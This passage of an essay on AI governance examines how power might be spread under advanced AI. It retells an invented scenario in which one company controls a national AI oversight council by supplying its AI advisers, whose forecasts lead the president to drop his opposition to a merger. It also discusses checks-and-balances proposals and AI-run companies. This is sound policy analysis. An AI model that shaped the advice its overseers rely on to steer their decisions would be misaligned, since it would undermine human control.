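80,000 Hours illustrates how such supervision could fail with an invented story. The US government puts all AI development under a council of nine. One company, Apex, holds three seats, but it also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. When the president tries to block Apex's merger with its main rival, the council's models predict economic collapse, and he gives up. Apex doesn't need a majority, because everyone else on the council relies on its AI to understand events. A voting rule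 can't fix that weakness. A supervised project would need advisers and auditors whose AI came from another developer, and a merger of all the developers would leave nobody to supply it.

*The Digital Gorilla* would divide power more widely than either approach, by having four parties check one another, with AI systems as one of the four. The paper lists five kinds of power, including money, physical force and control over what people know, and a group with little of one kind might make up for it with another. But its proposals assume a liberal democracy with working courts and markets, and it leaves authoritarian states for later study. This is a large gap, because people would most need to restrain a ruler who had already escaped the courts.

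A more radical way to spread power would be to create a great many AI-run organisations. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes companies that AI systems would run and identifiable people would own. Each could hold property, sign contracts and lose its money in court. Companies that profited from a working legal system would have a reason to defend it together if one of them went rogue. A cartel of thousands of companies would be very hard to hold together, but so would an alliance of them against a ruler.

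Arbel and colleagues consider the objection that these companies might come to own most of the economy. They answer that governments could tax the companies and share out the money, and that people could still vote for politicians who promised to do so. This answer depends on governments continuing to obey voters after governments no longer need those voters' work.
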